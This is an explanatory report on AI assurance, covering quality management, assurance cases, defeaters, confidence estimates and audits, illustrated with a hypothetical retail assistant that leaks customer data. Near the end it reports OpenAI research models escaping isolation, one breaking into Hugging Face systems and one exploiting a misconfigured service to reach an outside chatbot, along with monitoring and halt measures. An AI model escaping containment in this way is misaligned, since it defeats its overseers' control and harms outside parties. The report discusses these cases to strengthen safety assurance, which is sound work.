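# Assurance of AI systems: how confidence that requirements are met is justified

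## What quality management, assurance and audit mean

AI assurance is the field concerned with whether people have good reason to believe that an AI system meets its requirements. These requirements may cover safety, security, accuracy, fairness or privacy, and they come from laws, technical standards, contracts and developers' own policies. AI assurance took most of its tools from other fields: quality management from manufacturing, the theory of assurance from the engineering of complex systems and software, and auditing from accountancy.

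Houghton and King (2024), in *AI Assurance Taxonomies*, surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers in the United Kingdom. Among leaders whose organisations already used AI, 86% expected to continue using it, but only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that they complied with UK regulations. Limited understanding of assurance techniques was among the most common reasons, at 50%.

Confidence in a developer's claim that a system meets a requirement can come from three sources. Quality management controls how the developer works. Assurance supports the particular claim with evidence and argument. An audit is an independent party's check of whether the claim is accurate. A developer can have any one of these without the other two.

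### A claim about personal data

In a hypothetical case, a developer's AI assistant answers questions from a retailer's customers. The assistant can look up orders and addresses, so a user might ask it for another customer's. The developer states that, until the next model change, the deployed assistant will reveal another customer's personal data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations in which a user asks for it. Many real statements about AI systems have this form.

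The statement is based on a requirement, a term that quality managers and software engineers define differently. Most quality managers take their vocabulary from ISO 9000, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The fifth edition, *Quality management* (2026), came out in May 2026. Its final English draft, from February 2026, defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard numbered 15026-1 that ISO issues jointly with two engineering bodies, is stricter. It treats a requirement as a statement worded precisely and without ambiguity.

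Shoppers expect the assistant to keep their addresses from strangers, and under ISO 9000 that expectation is a requirement even if nobody wrote it down. But nobody can test an assistant against an unwritten expectation, so "requirement" here means a stated need or obligation. In the example, it is a clause in the retailer's contract that sets the ceiling at 1 in 1,000.

Conformity is the fulfilment of a requirement. (ISO lists "conformance" as a deprecated synonym.) Whether the assistant conforms depends on its actual behaviour, regardless of what anyone knows about it. It conforms if its true rate is 1 in 1,500, even though nobody has tested it, and does not conform if the rate is 1 in 700, even if the developer has extensive documentation.

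A claim is a true-or-false statement that a defined property holds within stated limits, conditions and time. The contract clause is a requirement because it specifies what the developer must achieve, while the developer's statement is a claim because it asserts that a property holds. "We take privacy seriously" is neither a requirement nor a claim. Evidence is the data that an argument for the claim refers to, and ISO/IEC/IEEE give the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits as examples. Their definition covers only data that validates a claim, but this report also includes data that counts against a claim, because it matters at least as much.

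Even if the claim is true, the assistant can still leak personal data. If 50,000 conversations a month include a request for someone else's data, the assistant can leak it in 49 of them and still conform. The claim also doesn't cover conversations in which the assistant volunteers a stranger's address without being asked.

It also matters who does the checking. The developer is the first party, and the retailer, as customer, is the second. A third party, such as a certification body or a regulator, is independent of both. ISO's (2025) draft guidelines on auditing use the same scheme, in which internal audits are first-party and audits of an organisation's suppliers are second-party. A customer that commissions a system often has the power to approve it. Buyers of off-the-shelf products are in a weaker position than the retailer, and ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that the independence of whoever approved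 the product can become an issue for them.

### Quality management, quality control and quality assurance

ISO defines quality as the degree to which a thing's inherent characteristics fulfil requirements, and quality management as "management with regard to quality". The second definition is not very informative without the four activities it covers: planning, control, assurance and improvement.

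In the example, the developer plans by setting the target rate, deciding which records the assistant may open and naming the person who approves a release. Quality control is the part of quality management "focused on fulfilling quality requirements". Here, staff run a set of test conversations before each release and hold back any version that leaks too often. Improvement raises the developer's ability to meet the requirement, perhaps by writing harder test conversations.

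Quality management also covers the response to failures. ISO distinguishes a correction, which removes a fault, from a corrective action, which removes its cause. Suppose a user gets a stranger's address from an AI assistant by pretending to be a courier. Blocking that wording is a correction. Changing the database permissions so that the assistant can open only the record of the person it is talking to is a corrective action.

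Quality assurance is the part of quality management "focused on providing confidence that quality requirements will be fulfilled". The published edition appears to keep these definitions. The French text of ISO (2026) defines quality assurance slightly differently, as giving confidence through conformity with the requirements, but the difference may only be due to translation.

According to the April 2025 draft of ISO's *Quality management* (2026), an organisation can provide such confidence by showing customers evidence, including monitoring results, that its management system and processes work. The developer might show the retailer its release procedure, its log of test runs and its record of how staff handled the last leak. A test run is quality control when the developer uses it to decide on a release, and the same run also contributes to quality assurance when the developer shows the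 retailer the results.

Most of this evidence concerns how the developer works, so it bears only indirectly on the assistant's behaviour. It is still useful, because control over the steps that produce something matters more when the product itself is hard to inspect. Quality managers often use the term "special processes" for those whose outputs nobody can readily or economically check for conformity. Training a language model seems to be one, since no inspection of the finished model directly reveals how often it will leak an address.

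Controlling the steps does not guarantee that the product conforms. ISO 9000 uses the term "concession" for permission to use or release something that fails its specified requirements, usually within set limits and for a limited time. A developer could release an assistant with a leak rate of 1 in 700 under a properly signed concession, and its quality management would be in good order. The April 2025 draft also cautions that "conformity to specification is insufficient if the specification is not what the customer wants". If shoppers would be appalled by 49 leaks a month, the ceiling is too high, and even perfect control will reliably produce a result they don't want.

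### Assurance

In engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE define assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", and add in a note that assurance is by definition about a claim. Assurance of the assistant therefore has to be about a specific claim, such as that it leaks in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the relevant conversations. That assurance would not justify confidence in a different claim, such as that its answers about refunds are correct.

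The important word in the definition is "grounds". A retailer may feel confident in a system because its developer is famous or because nobody has complained yet, but those are poor grounds. Good grounds consist of evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers often write both down in a document called an assurance case.

Two beliefs can need such grounds. The first is that the system, as built and operated, meets its specification, such as a leak rate below the ceiling. The second is that the specification meets real needs, such as a ceiling that is low enough and a leak rate that counts the right conversations. Developers' statements about AI systems mostly address the first belief, but a customer deciding whether to hand over its database needs grounds for both.

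The standard also explains why work that doesn't change an estimate can be worth paying for. Suppose one test finds 1 leak in 2,000 conversations and another finds 100 leaks in 200,000. Both put the rate at 1 in 2,000, well under the ceiling of 1 in 1,000. A true rate above the ceiling is still quite possible after 2,000 conversations but very unlikely after 200,000, provided that the test conversations resemble real ones. The larger test therefore gives much stronger grounds for believing that the rate is under the ceiling. How strong the grounds need to be depends on how much the customer relies on the system. ISO/IEC/IEEE expect the demand to be greatest where a system is complex or new, or where it uses technology with a history of problems, such as software.

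The vocabulary needs some care when applied to AI. This ISO/IEC/IEEE standard excludes the assurance of services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, which describes a deployed assistant fairly well. It also excludes the details of how to measure any particular property. The definitions still apply well enough, but engineers will need other sources to decide how many conversations to test or what to do when users change their behaviour.

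### Audit

Jakob Mökander and three co-authors define auditing as "a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence" about an organisation's actions or properties, followed by a report to the people concerned. Their definition is quoted in the *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NTIA's own definition adds that the evaluation uses transparent criteria. Without criteria, an expert can still give an opinion of the assistant but can't determine whether it passes or fails.

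NTIA allows an audit either to verify only the developer's claims or to assess the system against wider criteria of trustworthiness, whatever the developer has claimed. The two can give opposite results. For example, if the developer honestly publishes a rate of 1 in 700, an auditor who checks that figure will find it accurate, but one who checks the assistant against the retailer's contract will find that it fails. Anyone who reads "independently audited" on a web page therefore needs to know what the auditor checked.

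In both cases the auditor contributes independence from the developer. The developer wrote the test conversations, chose which results to report and profits if the retailer believes them. The auditor has less reason to overlook problems and can ask for records that the developer left out. How much this independence helps depends on how much the auditor gets to see and who pays for the work.

### The three compared

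| | Object examined | Examiner | Who benefits | What a good result says about the example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | How the developer plans, controls and improves its work | The developer; sometimes a customer or a certification body | The developer's managers, and customers through quality assurance | The developer has a working routine for keeping leaks under the ceiling and for dealing with those it finds | The routine runs as planned, yet its tests miss a common way of leaking, and the true rate is 1 in 700 |
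| Assurance | The claim, with the evidence and argument for it | Usually the developer, who assembles the grounds; anyone relying on them can examine them | Whoever must decide whether to depend on the assistant | There is good reason to believe that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 until the next model change | The test conversations differ from real ones, an assumption is false, or the developer left out bad results |
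| Audit | The developer's statement, or the assistant itself, against stated criteria | A party independent of the developer | Customers, regulators and members of the public who cannot check for themselves | Someone without a stake in the answer checked the figure and found it accurate | The auditor saw too little or depends on the developer for fees, or the figure is accurate but answers the wrong question |

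The rows differ most in how well they hold up over time. The claim in the example lapses with the next model change, and so do the assurance and the audit of it. The developer's routine survives the change, and it may be the only one of the three that the retailer has on the day a new model goes live. This advantage of quality management explains why customers ask about process even when they would rather have a number. A good routine makes a low leak rate on the new model more likely, but it doesn't measure that rate.

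The opposite also happens. A small developer with no written procedures might commission one very large, well-designed test, and so have excellent grounds for its claim about the current model. The retailer could rely on the figure this month but would have almost no evidence about the next release.

The three are also connected. Test results from quality control and audit reports can both serve as evidence for the developer's claim. A retailer that receives all three should therefore ask whether they rest on separate work. If the auditor only reread the developer's test log, and the argument for the claim rests on the same log, a weak test would undermine all three.

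### Why the same words mean different things

ISO/IEC/IEEE acknowledge that different communities use the word "assurance" differently. For quality managers, quality assurance is the part of quality management that an organisation does so that its customers will trust it. For accountants, assurance is a service in which an independent practitioner examines information that somebody else prepared and gives a conclusion to the people who rely on that information. The best-known kind is the audit of a company's accounts. For engineers, assurance means the grounds for believing a claim, whoever supplies them.

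Governments have added two more definitions. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and defines assurance as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, document, product or organisation. For AI, that something is trustworthiness. NTIA instead defines AI assurance as the product of informational and evaluative practices, which can give "justified confidence" that a system works in context "in a trustworthy fashion and as claimed". It credits the phrase "justified confidence" to the international software standards, so its definition is close to the engineers'. Assurance is therefore something a developer does in the UK definition, something it has in the engineers' and a service it buys in the accountants'.

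A well-designed test of the leak rate gives grounds for believing the claim whether or not a standards body has approved the method. An engineer therefore need not accept the UK government guidance's further statement that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A common method does, however, make it easier for outsiders to judge the result and compare developers.

A "level of assurance", another accounting term, is how confident an auditor is in a conclusion. A high level can sound like praise, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that an auditor could in principle reach a high-assurance conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor.

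The meaning of "audit" is also disputed. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use the word only for examinations of the technology and its outcomes, and use "assurance" for work that also covers the development process. They associate audits with punishment and checks after deployment, and assurance with constructive help throughout a system's life. They acknowledge that this is a choice and that other researchers have used "audit" for the whole range. They trace the distinction to business accounting, where they say an audit verifies a company's statements and an assurance examines the processes behind them. Few accountants would draw the line there, because they count an audit as one kind of assurance engagement and examine a company's internal controls as part of it.

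Business leaders surveyed by Houghton and King, by contrast, thought of an audit as a formal, external exercise, concerned more with compliance with high-level principles than with how a system performs. They saw performance as a matter for testing. A privacy audit in Kim and colleagues' sense would involve trying to extract addresses from the assistant, but many of the managers paying for one would expect a review of policies. Only half of the respondents said that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" had different meanings. For the work of making sure that AI does what it should, 10% preferred the term "AI assurance", 20% "AI quality assurance" and 30% "AI governance". One interviewee at a bank found "AI assurance" too woolly.

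Published audits tend to be technical. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on AI audits, found that most performance evaluations focus on the model, even those presented as audits of a whole system. It cites an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, that reported only model-level measures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model catches. In the personal-data example, whether an address leaks depends partly on the model and partly on which records the surrounding software lets it open, so testing the model alone will not reveal a badly set permission. The same review calls assurance cases a common approach to auditing, whereas ISO/IEC/IEEE list audits among the evidence that an assurance case can contain.

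Sources use the terms "third party" and "second party" inconsistently. Kim and colleagues define third parties as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include a privacy office in the same company, which ISO would class as first-party. A second party is normally the customer, but NTIA describes a "contracted second party" that audits a developer's system, which could mean a consultancy the developer hired.

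From here on, "assurance" on its own has the engineers' meaning of grounds for justified confidence in a stated claim. The claim is true or false, so we can always ask whether the grounds are good enough. Under the British definition, an organisation can do a lot of assurance and learn very little. "Quality assurance" is always written in full and refers only to an activity within quality management. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of whether stated criteria are met or stated information is accurate, and it may cover procedures, records or the system's behaviour. The NTIA uses "audit" only for independent evaluations. Here the word also covers a developer's audit of itself, which is always called an "internal audit". A third party is independent of both developer and customer. The accountants' sense of assurance appears only in the phrase "audit assurance", which means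 the confidence that an independent audit adds. If the developer sends the retailer its own test results, the retailer may gain assurance, perhaps a good deal of it, but it gains no audit assurance until somebody independent has checked them.

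## When confidence that a requirement is met is justified

A retailer can't judge the grounds for a claim until it knows exactly what the developer is claiming. The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of a claim includes a limit on the uncertainty about the property's value, as well as the property, its limits, the conditions and the duration. The conditions and duration can also be uncertain.

### The parts of a claim

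The developer's statement about leaks from its assistant is more precise than many public statements about AI, but it omits some parts of the definition.

| Part | Developer's statement | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Revealing another customer's personal data when a user asks for it | The share of conversations in which the assistant discloses the name, address, contact details or orders of anyone but the signed-in customer, out of all conversations in which the user asks for such details |
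| Limit on the value | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Permitted uncertainty | None stated | At most a 5% chance that the share is 1 in 1,000 or higher |
| Duration | Until the next model change | From release until the first change to the model, its instructions or its database permissions, and for 90 days at most |
| Uncertainty about the duration | None stated | None from outside suppliers, because the developer hosts the model itself |
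| Conditions | The assistant is deployed | Signed-in customers type in English on the retailer's website |
| Uncertainty about the conditions | None stated | Up to 2% of conversations may be in another language |

Without the additions, the retailer and the developer could disagree after a leak about whether a first name counts as personal data, or whether new instructions for the assistant count as a model change. The 90-day limit is needed because users share tricks for making the assistant leak, so it may leak more often over time even if nobody changes it.

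The 1 in 1,000 and the 5% are easy to confuse. The first is a ceiling on how often the assistant leaks, and the second is the chance that the developer is wrong about that ceiling. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sunshine are wrong one time in 20. The forecaster can attach 95% confidence to such a prediction, and that figure depends on the quality of the forecasting. More testing can likewise reduce the developer's 5%, but it doesn't change the leak rate.

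A claim should state how long it holds, because evidence goes out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready, and then she edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one. Similarly, the rewritten claim lapses when somebody widens the assistant's database permissions, because the leak test was run under the old ones.

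### How vague claims escape test

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, gives every system the same top-level claim: within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. If the retailer's assistant leaked 300 addresses in a month, its developer could still defend this claim by arguing that the requests were outside the defined scope or that the risk was acceptable. On its own, the claim is compatible with almost any test result. It does no harm at the top of a longer argument if the statements below it are precise, and the framework does require risk assessments, explicit arguments and completion criteria.

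Under the same framework, a system is "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. "Assured" therefore partly describes the stakeholders' state of mind, so a persuasive presentation could make a system "assured" without improving the grounds for confidence.

Barrett and colleagues work with a published template that contains the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". No finite amount of testing could establish this absolute claim, and a single novel attack would refute it. They suggest that a developer could instead claim that the probability of harm above a stated number of dollars or deaths is no more than a stated percentage. The developer can have more confidence in this weaker claim. A reader comparing two developers therefore has to consider both how strong each claim is and how confident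 the developer is in it. A developer that is 99% sure the probability is at most 1 in 100 has not necessarily done better than one that is 90% sure it is at most 1 in 1,000.

### Building an assurance case

An assurance case sets out the argument that leads from evidence to a claim. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case, an assurance case about safety, in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s and the practice of organising it around claims to the 1990s.

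An assurance case breaks its top claim into sub-claims that would have to be true for it to hold. These may break down further until every branch ends in a statement that evidence can support directly. The step from a group of sub-claims to the claim above them is called an inference, and the author has to explain why each one works. The author also lists assumptions so that readers can question them.

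Assurance cases sometimes omit the argument connecting evidence to a claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a case that does this for its claim about novel cyberattacks. Readers of such a case can see that someone ran tests, but not why those tests are relevant to the claim.

Assuming the stated conditions hold, a small case for the rewritten privacy claim could have five sub-claims. It adapts Bloomfield and Rushby's example about what makes a software test trustworthy.

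| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | On requests like those in the test, a leak detector flags fewer than 1 in 1,250 conversations | Log of the test conversations |
| Detector | The detector, a program that searches replies for personal data, misses no more than one leak in five | Staff reread a sample of conversations by hand |
| Requests | Real requests are no better at extracting data than the test requests | Comparison with logs from the retailer's previous assistant |
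| Version | The deployed assistant has the same model, instructions and permissions as the tested one | Configuration records |
| Stability | Users will not find better ways of extracting data before the claim lapses | Trend in leaks during the previous assistant's first 90 days |

If the detector catches at least 80% of leaks and flags fewer than 1 in 1,250 conversations, the true leak rate on test requests is below 1 in 1,000, because 1/1,250 divided by 0.8 is 1/1,000. The other three sub-claims extend this result to real requests, to the deployed version and to the whole 90 days. If all five are true, the leak rate must be under the ceiling.

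ISO/IEC/IEEE call an argument valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The argument would not be valid if the developer had written only that the detector "works well". A detector that misses one leak in three works fairly well, but a flagged rate of 1 in 1,250 would then mean a true rate of 1 in 833.

An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. If the detector actually misses half of all leaks, the case above is still valid, because its logic has not changed, but it is unsound because a premise is false. A reader can check validity from the written argument alone, but checking soundness requires examining the detector, the logs and the deployed software.

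The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of an assurance case requires a sound argument. This is very hard to meet, because nobody can be certain that every premise about a working system is true. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a more attainable standard, in which the premises need only be reasonable or plausible, but each step of the argument should be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them. In current practice, many steps are inductive, so the sub-claims only make the claim likely.

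They prefer deduction because it makes doubts harder to overlook. Turning an inductive step into a deductive one usually requires an extra premise, which they call a side claim. For example, if a case lists three ways a test could mislead, the side claim is that there are no others, and it needs its own evidence. An author who can't close the gap should mark it openly in the case.

### Attacking the case

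A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a case. Suppose the retailer's complaints log shows 70 confirmed leaks in a month with 50,000 requests for other people's data. That rate, about 1 in 700, directly contradicts the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby call such evidence a rebutting defeater. Because the argument is valid, at least one of its premises must be false, but the retailer doesn't yet know which.

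An undercutting defeater is instead a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, staff may have checked the leak detector on the previous assistant, which always wrote addresses in the same format. The new assistant might write "the blue house opposite the station", and the old check doesn't show whether the detector would recognise that as an address. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar check, made against an earlier version of a system whose requirements have since changed slightly, and conclude that without further information the check is worth nothing.

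To find weak evidence of this kind, they compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum. Where e is the evidence and c the claim, the formula is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

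A score near 1 means the evidence strongly favours the claim, a score near 0 means it hardly helps tell whether the claim is true or false, and a negative score means it counts against the claim. For simplicity, suppose the assistant's true leak rate is either 1 in 1,500 or 1 in 700, and that 100 test conversations produce no leaks. The probability of this result is 94% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher one, so the score is only 0.04. The developer could truthfully announce that it found no leaks in testing, but this would be almost worthless as evidence. After 5,000 conversations without a leak, the score would be 0.96. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against putting numbers on these probabilities, and think rough judgements of low, medium and high already help.

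When somebody raises a defeater, the developer can show that it is mistaken, strengthen the case or change the system. To resolve the detector problem, staff might only need to reread a fresh sample of conversations. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in a claim justified when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion, and somebody has examined the residual doubts and consciously accepted them. Nobody can directly confirm that no such doubt remains, because a doubt that nobody has thought of is not in any record. But a reader can see who searched for defeaters, how hard they searched and what they did about the ones they found.

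Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a countercase, in which a separate team argues that the top claim is false. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

### How much confidence the whole case deserves

Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims. If they are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Often the developer won't know how the sub-claims are related, but the probability is at least 75% in any case, because the five doubts of 5% can add up to at most 25%. If the sub-claims were all true or all false together, the probability would be 95%.

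Five statements that each look nearly certain can therefore leave an almost one-in-four chance that at least one is false. The rewritten claim permits only a 5% chance that the leak rate is too high, so to establish it through the five sub-claims, the developer would need to be about 99% sure of each.

Barrett and colleagues found the same difficulty in a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. The fragment had seven components, and reaching 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% in each, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added the doubts. A complete case would have many more components. They point out that a different structure, such as several diverse arguments for the same claim, might do better. A second argument helps little, though, if it depends on the same leak detector as the first.

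When a step is not deductive, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the sum of the doubts as a conservative estimate, but the sum is conservative only if it includes the doubt about the step itself. A further 5% doubt about whether the five sub-claims are enough lowers the guaranteed minimum to 70%.

Engineers accept the arithmetic but disagree about whether the numbers that go into it are meaningful. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments, and that every method gave implausible results when they slightly altered its original examples. In *Assurance 2.0*, the person writing the argument therefore makes its steps deductive and deals with defeaters before estimating confidence, which can be in words rather than numbers.

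Another approach is to count defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", which give the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, so a case with nine of its ten defeaters resolved would score 9|10. Confidence should rise as the developer resolves more defeaters, but the method does not define by how much. It also gives the same weight to a spelling mistake in the test log as to a wrongly set database permission. A team that searches harder for defeaters may also end up with a worse-looking score.

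Barrett and colleagues think numerical estimates are worth attempting despite these problems. The estimates can help a developer decide which doubts to investigate first and when it has done enough work. To make them easier to reproduce, the researchers used large language models instead of human experts in a Delphi exercise (a structured way of pooling expert judgements). Reproducibility helps an outsider retrace an estimate, but a panel of models can be consistently wrong.

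They also found that producing the estimates was hard but improved the case. Improving the case seems to be the best use of the numbers. In the privacy example, raising confidence in each sub-claim from 95% to 99% raises confidence in the whole from 77% to 95%, yet hardly anyone can tell whether they are 95% or 99% sure that test requests resemble real ones. The developer can see from the calculation that its case has too many weak points, but the retailer shouldn't treat the final percentage as a measurement.

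### The danger of arguing for safety

The main objection to assurance cases is that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to conclude that it is. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. Preparing the case became a paperwork exercise, and they missed serious design flaws that they should have caught.

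Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generalized the objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and that safety engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for a similar reason. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea of risk cases, which AI researchers have since revived for use alongside safety cases.

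The objection has also come up in AI, where Feakins and colleagues respond to the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system is retired. In their view, "paper safety", in which a document rubber-stamps a decision already made, results from doing safety cases badly. The Nimrod safety case supports both sides to some extent. It was done badly, but the format didn't prevent this, and the finished document made the aircraft look safer than it was.

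Defenders also point out that an explicit argument is easier to criticize than an unexplained decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a structured case could help developers and third parties spot shortcomings in a risk assessment of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. This only helps if someone looks for those shortcomings. Bloomfield and Rushby designed the search for defeaters, the weighing of evidence and the countercase largely to counter confirmation bias. They also consider good external reviewers effective against it, but note that reviewers are usually involved only occasionally and late. Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the developer to have the explicit job of finding flaws in the case.

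These remedies are sensible, but there is little evidence that they work. Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers, and in 2020 still listed countercases among the ideas that needed evaluation. A developer's own team could also fill a defeater log with trivial doubts and resolve them all. Independent checkers have less reason to do this, but they need enough access.

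### Assurance cases for AI systems

Safety cases are new to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues report that by early 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute had started a research programme on them. Barrett and colleagues describe several types of argument for a safety case, including inability arguments (the system cannot cause the harm), control arguments (safeguards would prevent the harm) and trustworthiness arguments (the system could cause the harm but won't).

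Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why methods from aviation or nuclear power don't transfer directly to AI. Engineers in those fields design components to a specification and largely know how they fail, whereas the developer of a large model discovers many of its abilities only after training. There may be no agreed right answer to test against, so a developer may instead argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That argument is only as good as the baseline, which often never had a formal safety assessment. If a company builds on another firm's model, the supplier can change the model without notice, and a claim may stop being valid without the company knowing. Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates and a case study of an AI system that evaluates government tenders. Templates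 can make safety cases easier to write and compare, though a well-organised case can still rest on poor evidence.

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. Most published cases for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests found no dangerous behaviour. But aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and the bird-strike test is only one step in the argument for their safety. For a language model, earlier decisions could include changing the training so that the model learns less about chemical and biological weapons. The comparison is limited because engineers understand the effect of a fan blade on an engine much better than the effect of a training document on a model. Evidence about how a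 developer trained its model can still support a case that would otherwise depend entirely on final tests.

Because AI models are difficult to understand, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby prefer a more radical approach, in which engineers trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts, called guards, that they can assure by conventional means. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls this the "dependability" approach and contrasts it with a "trustworthy" approach, in which engineers seek assurance of the AI component itself. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object that attention is moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and urge the reverse.

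If ordinary software lets the retailer's assistant open only the signed-in customer's record, the model cannot look up a stranger's address, whatever the user writes. Most of the argument about detectors and test requests becomes unnecessary, and engineers can inspect the permission check line by line. They would still have to show that other customers' data doesn't reach the model by another route, such as its training data. Guards are much harder to build where no simple rule separates safe from unsafe actions. For instance, a self-driving car's guard may itself need AI to recognise a pedestrian.

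OpenAI became interested in safety cases after its own safeguards failed. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards and reviews the company applies from a model's training to its public release.

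A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes OpenAI's safety reviews. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and if the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. This is close to the dependability approach. Once staff and customers use the model, it needs access to the internet and other systems, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behaviour, which is much harder to assure.

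Claims about isolation have had defeaters too. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a misconfigured service that looks up internet addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Either incident would rebut a claim that models in training cannot reach the internet. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers. Teams of its strongest models also continually try to break out, which in effect automates part of the search for defeaters.

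The company also says that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This claim has a clearly defined property and limit, but it does not cover the time before a person or automated system gives the order. In the September incident, monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A case that a breakout would end quickly therefore also needs a sub-claim about how reliably and how soon monitoring would detect it.

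## What an audit adds by checking whether a claim is accurate

OpenAI supplied the figures on its 35-second halt and on the September incident, so people outside the company can either take its word for them or look for an independent check. Investors have the same problem with company accounts, and accountants have developed detailed rules for checking those. The main international rules for checking statements about anything other than past financial results are in ISAE 3000, which national accountancy bodies reissue, for example as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015). An "assurance engagement" under these rules is an audit in the broad sense of an independent check against stated criteria.

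The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which wrote ISAE 3000, does not seem to be planning a standard for AI. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists no such project, only some early research into audits of other specific subjects. Sustainability reports now have their own standard, which applies to reporting periods from 15 December 2026, according to FM magazine's *IAASB withdraws one standard after approval of broader one*. Auditors of AI claims have to work from the general rules, which may be enough to begin with. Mark Cankett, a partner at the accounting firm Deloitte, argued at a conference described in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) that these auditors can reuse much of what the profession has already built.

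### Who takes part and what they examine

An engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties: a responsible party, a practitioner and intended users. In the personal-data example, the developer is responsible for the assistant and an audit firm is the practitioner. The retailer is an intended user because it will decide whether to connect its customer database. The developer may also use the result but can't be the only intended user, because the engagement is meant to give someone else more confidence.

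The developer often both measures the leak rate and hires the auditor. ISAE 3000 permits this, although auditors may be less independent when the company they are auditing pays them.

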